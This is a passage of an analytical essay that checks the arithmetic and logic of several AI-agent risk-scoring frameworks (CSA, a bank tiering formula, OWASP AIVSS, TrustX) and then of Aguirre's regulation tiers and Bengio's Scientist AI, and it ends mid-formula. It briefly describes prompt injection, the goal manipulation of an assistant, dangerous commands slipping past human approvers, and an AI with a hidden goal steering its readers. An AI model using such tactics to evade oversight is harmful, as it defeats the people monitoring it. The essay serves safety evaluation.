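The Cloud Security Alliance says assessors score each factor on a five-point scale, but the scale it prints has three points: 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high. Four ratings of 3 multiply to 81, which is the worst possible score on a three-point scale. On a five-point scale, 3 is the middle rating and the worst possible score is 625.

In the first of two worked examples, a tool that suggests marketing content rates 1 on every factor and scores 1. In the second, an agent that can change a company's live rules about who may use which systems rates 3 for criticality, 2 for autonomy, 3 for permission and 3 for impact. The Alliance gives its score as 48, but 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 is 54. A single mistyped rating can't explain the error, because changing any one of the four to another whole number never produces 48, and neither does any combination of four whole-number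 ratings from 1 to 3. The same 48 had appeared two weeks earlier in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), a preview of the framework. The error matters little because there is no cut-off between 48 and 54.

The Alliance's practical argument for multiplying is that small improvements to a system's autonomy limits or permissions can cut the total substantially. The arithmetic in the corrected example supports this. Lowering permission from 3 to 2 takes the score from 54 to 36, and lowering it to 1 takes it to 18. If the assessor had added the four ratings instead, lowering permission from 3 to 1 would have reduced the total only from 11 to 9.

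But lowering permission from 3 to 1 is a big change. The agent would lose its power to change live systems and could only read data that isn't sensitive, so it could no longer do its job. A small change, such as making the agent's credentials expire sooner, would probably leave permission at 3 and the score at 54.

The four factors also overlap. The Alliance defines impact as the plausible harm given the autonomy and permissions the company has granted. An agent that can only read harmless data should therefore get a lower rating for impact as well as for permission. If both ratings drop from 3 to 1, the score falls from 54 to 6, because permission counts twice, directly and through impact.

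### Scales that start at 1

A system with no access gets the lowest permission rating, 1, the same as one with narrow read-only access, and its score can still be as high as 27. A company can never bring the score to zero, whatever it removes. With factors that run from 0 to 1, removing access removed all the risk. Here, moving permission from the highest rating to the lowest cuts the score by two-thirds. On a five-point scale it would cut the score by four-fifths, and on a ten-point scale by nine-tenths. How much a company can lower its score by restricting access therefore depends on how many points the designers put on the scale.

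Starting the same scale at 0 can even reverse a ranking. Suppose one system rates high on three factors and low on the fourth, while another rates medium on all four:

| System | Product if low, medium, high = 1, 2, 3 | Product if low, medium, high = 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High, high, high, low | 3 × 3 × 3 × 1 = 27 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Medium on everything | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |

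The assessor has not changed a single judgement about either system, only the numbers that stand for "low", "medium" and "high".

Starting the scale at 1 rather than 0 is often more accurate, because a system with a low permission rating can usually still read something, and a person who reviews its recommendations can miss a bad one. The Cloud Security Alliance also warns that low risk does not mean no risk. Like the lung cancer rates, its score then never falls to zero. But the epidemiologists measured their multipliers from deaths, while the factor of 3 between low and high autonomy comes from the numbers used to label the scale.

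Hospitals have the same difficulty with an older score. In failure mode and effects analysis, which they borrowed from the aerospace and car industries, a team lists the ways a process could go wrong, rates each for severity, probability and detectability, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three ratings. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, call this mathematically flawed because the ratings are only ranks. The same one-point increase can also change the product by very different amounts. With the other two ratings at 8, raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64, but with the others at 3 and 8, raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 24. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are possible scores.

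The Alliance's score has similar gaps. Its 81 combinations of ratings produce only 15 different scores, and the two highest are 81 and 54. Twelve combinations give 18. One describes the agent in the worked example after its permissions were cut. Another describes an unimportant system (criticality 1) that acts entirely alone (3), has wide permissions (3) and could do moderate damage (2). The two need quite different remedies, and the Alliance sensibly tells assessors to keep the four ratings along with the score.

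Two car industry bodies replaced the product of the three ratings in their 2019 handbook with a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority to each combination, as Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)* describes. A table for the Alliance's four factors would have a manageable 81 entries. It would let the designers decide case by case whether low autonomy should make up for high impact, instead of applying one formula to every case.

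### No likelihood, and safeguards counted too early

None of the four factors measures how likely a system is to fail. An agent that fails at one task in ten gets the same score as one that fails at one in a million, if both do the same job with the same permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance deliberately gives likelihood little weight, reasoning that threats change while the potential consequences of a failure stay much the same. That is a decent reason to plan for the worst case, but a company can't use the score to decide whether a more reliable model is worth paying for.

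Another problem is that safeguards affect the score used to choose them. A company is meant to calculate the score first and use the resulting tier to choose its safeguards, but the Alliance tells assessors to lower the autonomy rating if the system has approval steps, circuit breakers or rollbacks, and to lower the permission rating if its credentials are short-lived. If a company plans to make its agent ask before every sensitive action, the plan lowers the score, which may put the agent in a tier that doesn't require the approval step. The company could avoid this by scoring the agent without any safeguards to choose which ones it needs, then scoring it again with them working to see how much risk is left.

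### A score that multiplies and adds

Banks already keep inventories of the statistical models they use and put the important ones through stricter checks. Narayanan and Nagaraj want to extend this practice to AI agents, and propose the formula

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is impact, from 1 to 10, meaning the most financial or operational harm that a wrong output could cause. A is autonomy, from 1 to 5. At 1 a person approves every action. At 2 actions go ahead after a delay unless someone intervenes, at 3 people review the logs daily, at 4 they see only the exceptions, and at 5 nobody reviews individual actions. T is a score for tools, which corresponds to access. Each tool adds points according to what it can do, and the total stops at 20:

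| Kind of tool | Points per tool |
|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 |
| Reads data from outside sources | 1 |
| Makes changes that someone can reverse | 2.5 |
| Makes irreversible changes, such as wire transfers | 5 |

The highest possible R is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more go into Tier 1, which has the strictest checks. Those that score from 15.2 up to 28.5 go into Tier 2, and the rest go into Tier 3.

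Autonomy multiplies impact in this formula but has no effect on the tool score. If the total is below the cap, a wire-transfer tool adds 0.4 × 5 = 2 points whether or not a person approves each transfer. In the Alliance's formula, by contrast, permission multiplies everything else.

### Sixty harmless tools

Narayanan and Nagaraj chose their formula over a simpler one that adds all the tool points to I × A without a cap. Their counterexample is a program that indexes a bank's logs and documents. It has an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 tools that only read internal data. The simpler formula gives it 2 + 30 = 32, which they object would rank a harmless indexer near the top tier just because it has so many tools. Their own formula caps the tool score at 20, so R is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, and the indexer goes into Tier 3.

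The objection is sound but overstated. Under the simple sum, the four most dangerous agents in the example inventory would score between 52.5 and 63, and the indexer would rank eighth of 17. That is still too high, because it would outrank three agents with much more consequential jobs, including one that values collateral. The indexer would also stay in Tier 3 without the cap, since the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 alone would give it a score of 13.2.

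Even with the cap, the indexer has the highest tool score of the 17 agents, at 20, compared with 13 for the agent that executes trades. Capping each kind of tool separately would make more sense. A sixtieth way to read a log adds very little danger, but under the present cap, a fifth way to move money irreversibly also adds nothing to the score, even though it might add a lot of danger.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also say they have proved that a large number of tools can never by itself lift an agent into a higher tier, but they prove only that tools contribute at most 8 points, which is less than the 15.2 needed for Tier 2. Tools can still move an agent up a tier if it already has points from other factors. For example, an agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 2 scores 8.4 without tools, which puts it in Tier 3. With 40 read-only tools, it scores 16.4 and moves up to Tier 2.

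### When a person approves every action

The multiplication causes more serious trouble with dangerous agents that work under supervision. Imagine an agent that prepares wire transfers, with an impact of 9 and the maximum tool score, and a person who approves each transfer. Its score is

0.6 × (9 × 1) + 0.4 × 20 = 13.4

This is below 15.2, so the agent goes into Tier 3 along with the indexer. If it acted alone, it would score 35, close to the maximum. No agent with an autonomy of 1 can leave Tier 3, because its highest possible score is 14. The scale starts at 1, so human approval never brings the score to zero, but the tier boundary has much the same effect.

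Tier 3 agents get the lightest tests. Before deployment, the bank only has to check that their outputs follow the expected pattern. Tier 1 agents also have to withstand prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. After deployment, the bank checks a Tier 1 agent's standing instructions for unauthorised changes every time the agent runs, and a Tier 3 agent's once a week. The bank would therefore not test the wire-transfer agent for prompt injection, on the assumption that whoever approves the transfers will notice a bad one.

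People who approve an agent's actions often miss dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, and approved or refused its commands. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, so ordinary users may be more careful. Still, ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, and the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so people seem to pay more attention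 when they have something substantial to judge.

Attention may also fade over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved the code 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines became 22% rarer. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the rise, and Yu and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. Even in the last tenth, the reviewers withheld approval more often than they gave it, a far stricter check than the one in the experiment.

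These figures give a rough idea of how many bad actions an approver would have to catch for the wire-transfer agent to belong in Tier 3. Lowering autonomy from 5 to 1 divides I × A by five, as if approval stopped four bad actions out of five. Suppose the bank instead set the autonomy rating at 5 times the share of bad actions that get past the approver. If the approver caught 13.6% of them, as the testers did, the rating would be 4.32 and the agent would score 31.3, which is Tier 1. To keep the agent in Tier 3, the approver would have to catch more than 73%. An employee who checks a few large transfers a day might well manage that, but one who clicks through hundreds probably would not, even though the agent is rated autonomy 1 in both cases.

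Approval can also lower the impact rating. Narayanan and Nagaraj give an impact of 10 to an agent that writes directly to a trading system without human confirmation, and 5 to one whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker. An assessor who follows these examples might lower the wire-transfer agent's impact to 5 and its autonomy to 1, both because a person approves the transfers. One safeguard would then reduce two terms of the product, as with permission and impact in the Alliance's score.

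### Seventeen invented agents

Narayanan and Nagaraj test their system on 17 invented agents with made-up ratings, not on losses from real agents. They calculate the tiers, then make the agent that executes trades fail its behavioural test. The system stops the six agents that depend on it, directly or through another agent, and leaves the other ten running. This tests how a failure spreads through the inventory. The risk score doesn't affect the result, because every agent downstream of a failure stops whatever its score. They chose this yes-or-no rule because a cut-off on the score would have stopped the riskiest agents even when nothing had gone wrong.

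The inventory can't show that multiplying impact by autonomy works better than some other rule, because agents with higher impact also tend to have higher autonomy. The four agents with an impact of 9 or 10 all have an autonomy of 4 or 5, and the three with an autonomy of 1 all have an impact of 2. A bank could sort all 17 agents into their current tiers by impact alone, ignoring autonomy and tools. Testing the product would require agents with high impact and low autonomy, and agents with low impact and high autonomy, just as the epidemiologists needed smokers who had never worked with asbestos.

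It would also need records of what went wrong, which Shebl and colleagues had for their hospital score. Two teams in English teaching hospitals had rated the possible failures in the use of two antibiotics, and the researchers compared the results with three years of incident reports. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of kinds the teams had not listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses. For the kinds they had listed, the probability ratings had little relation to how often staff reported them. Twenty-two reports is a small sample, and staff may not report every mistake, but neither the Cloud Security Alliance nor Narayanan and Nagaraj offer even this much evidence that a higher score means more harm.

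## Two scores in which one high factor can be enough

In the bank formula, a low autonomy rating could put an agent with dangerous tools in the most lightly tested tier. Two other scores for AI agents make it much harder for a low rating to offset a high one. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, scores flaws in agents from 0 to 10, and since March 2026 either a severe flaw or a long list of agent-like features has been enough for a high score. The TrustX framework sorts whole agents into three tiers, and a single top rating puts an agent in the highest tier.

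### Severity and ten agent factors

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. In CVSS, an assessor answers questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, what privileges the attacker needs, and how much damage would follow. Experts have grouped the possible sets of answers and given each group a score. The calculator looks up the group's score and subtracts a little if the flaw is milder than the worst one in the group. The result runs from 0 to 10, where 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 or more is Critical.

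OWASP argues that the same flaw is worse in an agent. Its example is SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary input field. The flaw might have a severity of 8 in a passive reporting tool, but the consequences could be catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the results to a competitor.

Assessors therefore also rate ten agent factors, each as 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present. In the current version these are autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changeable identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification. The ratings add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10. Autonomy and tools (the factor closest to access) together contribute at most two points. None of the ten factors measures how well the agent does its work.

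### The average

OWASP released version 0.5 as a draft on 30 July 2025, according to TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025). It used the formula

Score = (Severity + Factor sum) / 2 × Threat multiplier

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw and 0.97 (the default) if a working exploit merely exists. OWASP chose a plain average because it considered the flaw and its agentic setting equally important.

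Averaging lets a low factor sum offset a high severity score. A severity-8 flaw in a system with no agent factors scores 4 before the threat multiplier, although the flaw is just as dangerous as it would be in any other software. The same problem appears in one of OWASP's own examples, in which an attacker adds malicious code to a popular open-source library and takes over every machine on which an agent loads it. The severity is 9.3, but the agent's features play almost no part in the attack, so the factor sum is 1 and the final score is 5.0, or Medium. OWASP wrote that the low factor sum "correctly moderates the very high CVSS score", but this is hard to accept because an attacker who controls the whole machine can do the same damage however simple the agent was.

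A year later, *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security study of a protocol that AI shopping agents use to make payments, still applied the average to 48 threats. In one of them, an attacker reuses a payment authorisation that a customer has already given. The severity is 8.9, just short of Critical, but the factor sum is only 4, so the score is 6.3. If several agents can reuse the authorisation at once, the factor sum rises to 5 and the score to 6.7. The study concentrates its attack demonstrations on the eight threats that score 7 or more, and this one isn't among them.

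### The formula that replaced it

The project's leader, Ken Huang, announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The formula is now

Score = [Severity + (10 − Severity) × (Factor sum / 10) × Threat multiplier] × Mitigation factor

Before mitigation, the score can't fall below the severity, and the agent factors raise it part of the way from there to 10. A severity-8 flaw with no agent factors now scores 8 instead of 4. With a factor sum of 5 and the default threat multiplier, it scores 8 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 8.97, which rounds to 9.0 and is rated Critical. The reused payment authorisation would score 9.3 instead of 6.3 on the same ratings.

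To see which rule this is, leave out the mitigation factor and put everything on a scale from 0 to 1. Let x be the severity divided by 10, and let y be the factor sum divided by 10, times the threat multiplier. The score becomes

x + (1 − x) × y = x + y − xy = 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)

This is the either-suffices model, in which a high x or a high y is enough for a high score. With all ten agent factors at 1 and the default threat multiplier, y is 0.97, so even a trivial flaw scores at least 9.7.

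Autonomy alone cannot do this, because y is an average of ten ratings. Full autonomy with nothing else makes y about 0.1 and adds less than one point to any score, and the same is true of unlimited tools. A system needs many agent features together to get a large increase.

### A multiplier that shrinks

OWASP calls agent features a "force multiplier" for technical flaws, but its formula doesn't multiply severity by them. A multiplier of 1.2 would add 0.4 points to a flaw with a severity of 2 and 1.6 points to one with a severity of 8. In version 0.8, when y is 0.5, the agent factors instead add 4 points to the milder flaw and 1 point to the more severe one.

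In two of OWASP's worked examples, the agent factors add very different amounts to the score. In one, an attacker types malicious instructions into an internet-facing agent, which uses its code-generation tools to infect the company's internal systems. The severity is 9.4 and the factor sum is 9, so the agent factors add 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52 and the score is 9.9. In the other, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant through conversation until it gives inaccurate answers. The severity is 2.1 and the factor sum is 6.5, so the agent factors add 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 and the score is 7.1, which is rated High. The code-writing agent has the higher factor sum, but its agent factors add about a tenth as much to its score.

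Half a point near the top of the scale may represent a lot of harm, since OWASP warns that the step from 5 to 6 isn't the same size as the step from 9 to 10. But OWASP also tells assessors to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so 9.4 and 9.7 get the same priority. The code-injection flaw would score 9.4 even in a system with no agent features. Those features were supposed to make it much worse, but under OWASP's advice they don't change how urgently it should be fixed.

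The small increase has the advantage of limiting double counting, since the severity score already includes some of what the agent can do. In the code-injection example, OWASP rates the damage as high because the agent can run code and connects to internal development tools, then also gives the agent full marks for tools. The either-suffices formula limits the effect because a severe flaw leaves little room for more points, whereas a true product would make the double counting worse.

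The either-suffices model also assumes that a flaw and an agent's features cause harm independently. This is reasonable for accidents, since an agent can delete the wrong files without anyone attacking it. But OWASP set out to measure how a feature makes an existing flaw worse, which the model doesn't describe.

### Patching, approving and mitigating

When agent factors supply most of a score, as they do for the manipulated assistant, OWASP advises companies to constrain the agent and says that patching the flaw alone won't materially reduce the risk. That claim follows from the formula. If a patch removed the flaw and cut the assistant's severity from 2.1 to 0, the formula would still give a score of 10 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 6.3. If the agent factors actually multiplied the severity, the score would be zero. The arithmetic is therefore not evidence for OWASP's advice, though the advice may well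 be right for this flaw because nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection.

Constraining the assistant would also have a limited effect on its score. OWASP suggests reducing autonomy, restricting tools, shortening memory and adding human oversight. But the assistant has no relevant tools to restrict, and its autonomy is already only 0.5. Removing all of its autonomy and memory would lower the score from 7.1 to 5.9. Most of the remaining points come from features such as unpredictability and control through natural language, which are hard to remove from anything built on a language model.

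Autonomy hardly affects the code-writing agent's score. If a person had to approve every action, the factor sum would fall from 9 to 8 and the unrounded score from 9.92 to 9.87, but the score would still round to 9.9. In the bank formula, the same safeguard divided the product of impact and autonomy by five.

The company could get a much bigger reduction by recording the approval step as a mitigation. The mitigation factor is 1 if safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong, meaning someone has validated them and the company can enforce them consistently. If the approval step qualified as strong, it would lower the score from 9.9 to 6.6. The assessor's choice of where to enter one safeguard would therefore move the flaw from Critical to Medium.

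Because 0.67 is the lowest value allowed, no mitigation can cut the score by more than a third, even if it blocks every known attack. OWASP justifies this floor by saying that agents behave in ways that tested safeguards can't fully anticipate. It calls the number provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. The justification is fair for the points that agent factors add, but the floor applies to the whole score. A severity-8 flaw with no agent factors still scores 5.4 behind strong safeguards, even though the flaw doesn't involve unpredictable agent behaviour.

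Even with the floor, strong mitigation limits the score to 6.7, which is Medium. One of OWASP's examples, a water-treatment agent that shuts off a city's supply after malware feeds it false readings, scores 9.2 but would score 6.1 with strong mitigation. A company that saves its closest reviews for High and Critical flaws would never closely review a system with strong safeguards, however much damage that system could do if the safeguards failed.

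### The same ten risks, scored twice

Both versions of AIVSS score one example of each of ten agent risks. The examples are much the same in both, but OWASP changed the list of factors slightly and raised every factor sum in the later version.

| Risk | Severity | Factor sum, 0.5 → 0.8 | Score, version 0.5 | Score, version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8.5 → 9.0 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 7.0 → 8.0 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
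| Orchestration exploit | 8.3 → 9.4 | 6.5 → 9.5 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 7.5 → 8.0 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 5.5 → 7.5 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Critical systems | 6.9 | 5.0 → 7.5 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 6.0 → 7.5 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 1.0 → 6.5 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 4.5 → 6.5 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 4.0 → 6.5 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

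The new formula accounts for nearly all of the rise in the supply-chain score, since it would have given 9.4 even with the old factor sum of 1. For goal manipulation, the formula accounts for about half of the rise, from 3.0 to 5.2, and the higher ratings account for the rest.

All ten risks changed label. Version 0.5 rated four of them High, five Medium and one Low, while version 0.8 rates seven Critical and three High. The order changed much less. Only the supply-chain attack moved more than two places, from eighth to joint third.

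*AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposal for listing an agent's permissions and other security-relevant properties, reports a similar pattern after scoring the same agents with two formulas. The rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order, but the formulas gave an agent the same label, out of five, only 46% of the time. Labels seem to depend heavily on the formula, which is a problem for OWASP's system because assessors are meant to go by the label. If seven of the ten core risks are Critical, and all Critical scores are equivalent, a security team can't learn much from the score about where to start. OWASP is developing decision trees to use alongside the scores, and these could separate cases that share a label.

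Keeping the scores current takes work too. OWASP calls for a new assessment whenever a change might alter the system's risk. In *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, Westcott (2026) counted 555 releases of OpenAI's Codex between January and mid-July 2026. If 3% of those releases made a relevant difference, a company would have to re-score each flaw more than 15 times in that period. Westcott works for a company that sells a different way of finding risky software, but the release counts come from public notes.

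### One high rating out of twelve

In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) rate the agent itself, rather than a flaw in it, on twelve dimensions scored from 1 to 3. One is autonomy, and several describe access: what the agent may do, how many systems it reaches, how sensitive its data is, and how data can leave. Others describe the possible damage, such as how many people it would affect and whether anyone could undo it. As in OWASP's list, no dimension measures skill.

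Assessors also choose one of the five autonomy levels that Feng and colleagues proposed, add up the twelve ratings and calculate their average. The tiers are as follows:

- High risk if any dimension rates 3, or if the agent has the highest autonomy level.
- Medium risk if the highest rating is 2, or if the average is at least 1.5. The third and fourth autonomy levels can also lift a borderline agent into this tier.
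- Low risk if every dimension rates 1 and the average is below 1.5.

Liu and colleagues say that the average rating separates Low from Medium, but it can't change an agent's tier. Any agent with a 3 is High, and any agent whose highest rating is 2 is at least Medium. The remaining agents have twelve 1s, so their average is exactly 1 and can't reach 1.5. Apart from the separate check on autonomy levels, the highest-rated factor alone determines the tier.

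Three of the illustrative agents that Liu and colleagues rate, and an invented one with a 2 on every dimension, show how far the tier and the average can disagree:

| Agent | Ratings of 3 | Total | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using agent | 2 | 25 | 2.08 | High |
| Decision-support system | 1 | 17 | 1.42 | High |
| Knowledge assistant | 0 | 14 | 1.17 | Medium |
| Invented agent, 2 on everything | 0 | 24 | 2.00 | Medium |

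The tool-using agent calls outside services, so it gets a 3 for the systems it reaches and another for the routes by which data can leave. It has nine 2s and a single 1 on the other dimensions. Lowering all nine 2s to 1 would reduce the average from 2.08 to 1.33, but the agent would still be High. It would become Medium if its owner lowered both 3s to 2, even though the average would fall only to 1.92. Lowering just one of the 3s would leave it High.

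### What a maximum gains and what it costs

The decision-support system is the strongest example in favor of the rule. It only gives advice, and a person makes the final decision, so most of its ratings are low. But it may work with regulated medical or financial records, so it is rated 3 for data sensitivity. An average would hide that rating. Liu and colleagues argue that "no amount of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk property", which is right when the property can cause serious harm by itself.

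Many of the twelve properties can't create a high risk on their own. Sensitive data leaks only if it has a way out, and the same decision-support system scores 1 on that property because its outputs are tightly constrained. Irreversibility matters only if the action does some damage. An agent that sends one person's birthday greetings can't unsend them, so a strict assessor would give it a 3 for reversibility and put it in the tier where companies may need their board's approval. In these cases the highest-factor rule treats a necessary factor as if it were sufficient.

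Many agents also end up in the top tier. Of the seven agent types that Liu and colleagues rate, four are High and three are Medium. Even an autocomplete tool that only suggests code is Medium, because it remembers the current session and can see confidential code. Scales with more dimensions tend to rate more agents High. If each dimension had a 10% chance of rating 3, independently of the others, 27% of agents would be High on a three-dimension scale and 72% on a twelve-dimension one. Real ratings tend to rise together, which would lower these percentages, but adding a dimension can never move an agent down a tier.

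Agents in the top tier may need very different safeguards. The decision-support system needs protection for its records, while an autonomous operations agent, with an average of 2.33, needs limits on what it does unattended. The framework recommends the same general safeguards for both: outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators. The rule also gives the owner of a High agent no reason to stop adding risk. For example, the decision-support system would stay in the same tier even if its owner let it act entirely by itself.

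Taking the maximum can understate danger as well as exaggerate it. The invented agent with twelve 2s can change files across several internal systems in chains of actions that are only partly reversible, but it shares the Medium tier with the autocomplete tool. An either-suffices rule would let those moderate ratings build up. Liu and colleagues' method has the same problem with groups of agents, because it gives a group the highest tier of any member. Two Medium agents that are dangerous only in combination would still be rated Medium.

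Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their rule is too restrictive. They mention voice technology that Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features, and credit it with drastically improving efficiency. They reply that stricter governance leads to better innovation in the long run, but offer no evidence for this. A stronger defence is that a first screening should err on the side of caution, since an unnecessary review usually does less harm than a serious risk that nobody noticed. That justifies a closer look at every agent with a 3, but not the most expensive safeguards for all of them. The average could serve as a rough guide to which High agents to examine first.

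This kind of caution works only if assessors give a 3 where it is warranted. Liu and colleagues say that transaction agents execute purchases and payments, and a 3 on their scale means full authority to execute transactions. Yet they give their typical transaction agent a 1 for authority, the rating for systems that only read or advise, and the agent ends up in the Medium tier. Correcting that rating to 3 would raise the agent's average only from 1.25 to 1.42 but would move it to the High tier.

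## Tool AI and Scientist AI: making systems safe by leaving one property out

The TrustX rule puts an agent in the top tier if it has even one high rating. Two proposals for building advanced AI assume nearly the opposite, that leaving out a single property is enough to prevent the worst outcomes. If so, developers could keep most of what makes AI useful and omit only the property that makes the combination dangerous.

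Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, proposed an early version of this idea in 2011, calling it "tool AI". He later illustrated it with Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver decide whether to take it. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then shows that action to a person, while the agent carries it out. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes this description at length, then argues that such tools won't last.

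### Counting strong properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI). He also reads the letters as autonomy, generality and intelligence. Intelligence here means competence at cognitive tasks, so it corresponds to capability. He thinks the most acute danger comes from systems high in all three, a combination that only humans had when he wrote.

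In his account, the least problematic systems have one of the three. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is extremely good at Go. Systems with two are more useful and riskier. Examples are a personal assistant that handles many kinds of task by itself but isn't especially skilled, and a brilliant general system that only answers questions. Aguirre proposes tiers of regulation based on how many of the properties are strong:

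| Tier | Strong properties | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on major harm, plus an off switch that nobody can remove |
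| RT-4 | Computing power above a fixed cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

(A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.)

Below RT-4, the tier number counts the strong properties, which is a sum with equal weights. But the requirements grow faster than the count. The first strong property adds a safety case at most, while the third requires a company to get permission before it starts training. A product can grow this way if its scale starts at 1, like the Cloud Security Alliance's. If a weak property scores 1 and a strong one scores 3, systems with zero, one, two and three strong properties score 1, 3, 9 and 27. Aguirre gives no such numbers, but his requirements rise in a similar way.

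Under Aguirre's liability rules, a developer whose system is strong in all three properties would face strict liability, meaning it would pay for any harm even if nobody had been careless. He notes that the law already treats owners of wild animals this way. Every company responsible for the system would share the liability, and executives could face criminal penalties for the worst misconduct. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, that it used little computing power, or that it is guaranteed to be safe. The developer would still be liable for negligence.

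If each property is scored 1 when present and 0 when absent, this extra liability equals the product of the three scores, which is 1 when all three properties are present and 0 otherwise. The minimum of the three scores gives the same result. Ordinary liability applies whichever properties are present, so the full rule is a constant plus a product.

Counting properties leaves out what a system is skilled at. Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That puts it in RT-2, which requires registration and audits. An AI that only answers questions but has expert knowledge of viruses would be strong in intelligence alone, so it would go in RT-1. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that this system should probably go in a higher tier. The count also leaves out access, so a system strong in all three properties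 would be in RT-3 even on a computer with no network connection.

The properties also tend to rise together. If an AI gets each step of a task right 97% of the time, it completes a 20-step task only 54% of the time, and somebody has to watch it. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time, and people will be tempted to let it run unsupervised. Aguirre accepts that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests limiting its ability to plan, or building it to avoid questions about what to do.

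### A scientist without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest leaving out a different property. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, is meant to explain and predict the world without trying to change it.

The Scientist AI proposal divides agency into three "pillars": affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness. Affordances, the actions open to a system, are close to access, and intelligence is close to capability. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes in the world to others, which is different from autonomy. A program that emails out the weather forecast every morning acts without approval but has no preference about the weather. Conversely, an agent that must ask permission for each step can still be pursuing a goal its owner would dislike.

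Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would be enough to mitigate "most categories of loss-of-control risk". Apart from the word "most", this matches a product or a minimum, since either is zero when any one factor is zero.

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that a drug is deadly, the answer should reflect both. The system also learns to treat a sentence such as "this drug is safe" as something somebody wrote, which may or may not be true. Bengio and colleagues worry that ordinary language models, which learn by imitating what people write, also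 pick up people's goals and deceptions.

The Scientist AI design removes goals and also restricts affordances, since the system can only output probabilities. If risk were a product of these factors and goals were certain to be absent, the risk would already be zero, and restricting affordances would not reduce it further. Bengio and colleagues include the second restriction because agency comes in degrees and safety measures need backups. The two restrictions could still fail together, because a system with a hidden goal would have a reason to use its answers to influence the people who read them.

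### The 2026 proof

Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in June 2025 to build this system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The main theoretical result so far is a theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The Predictor is the part of Scientist AI that estimates probabilities. A guardrail withholds its answer if providing it seems to add too much danger compared with giving no answer.

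The theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

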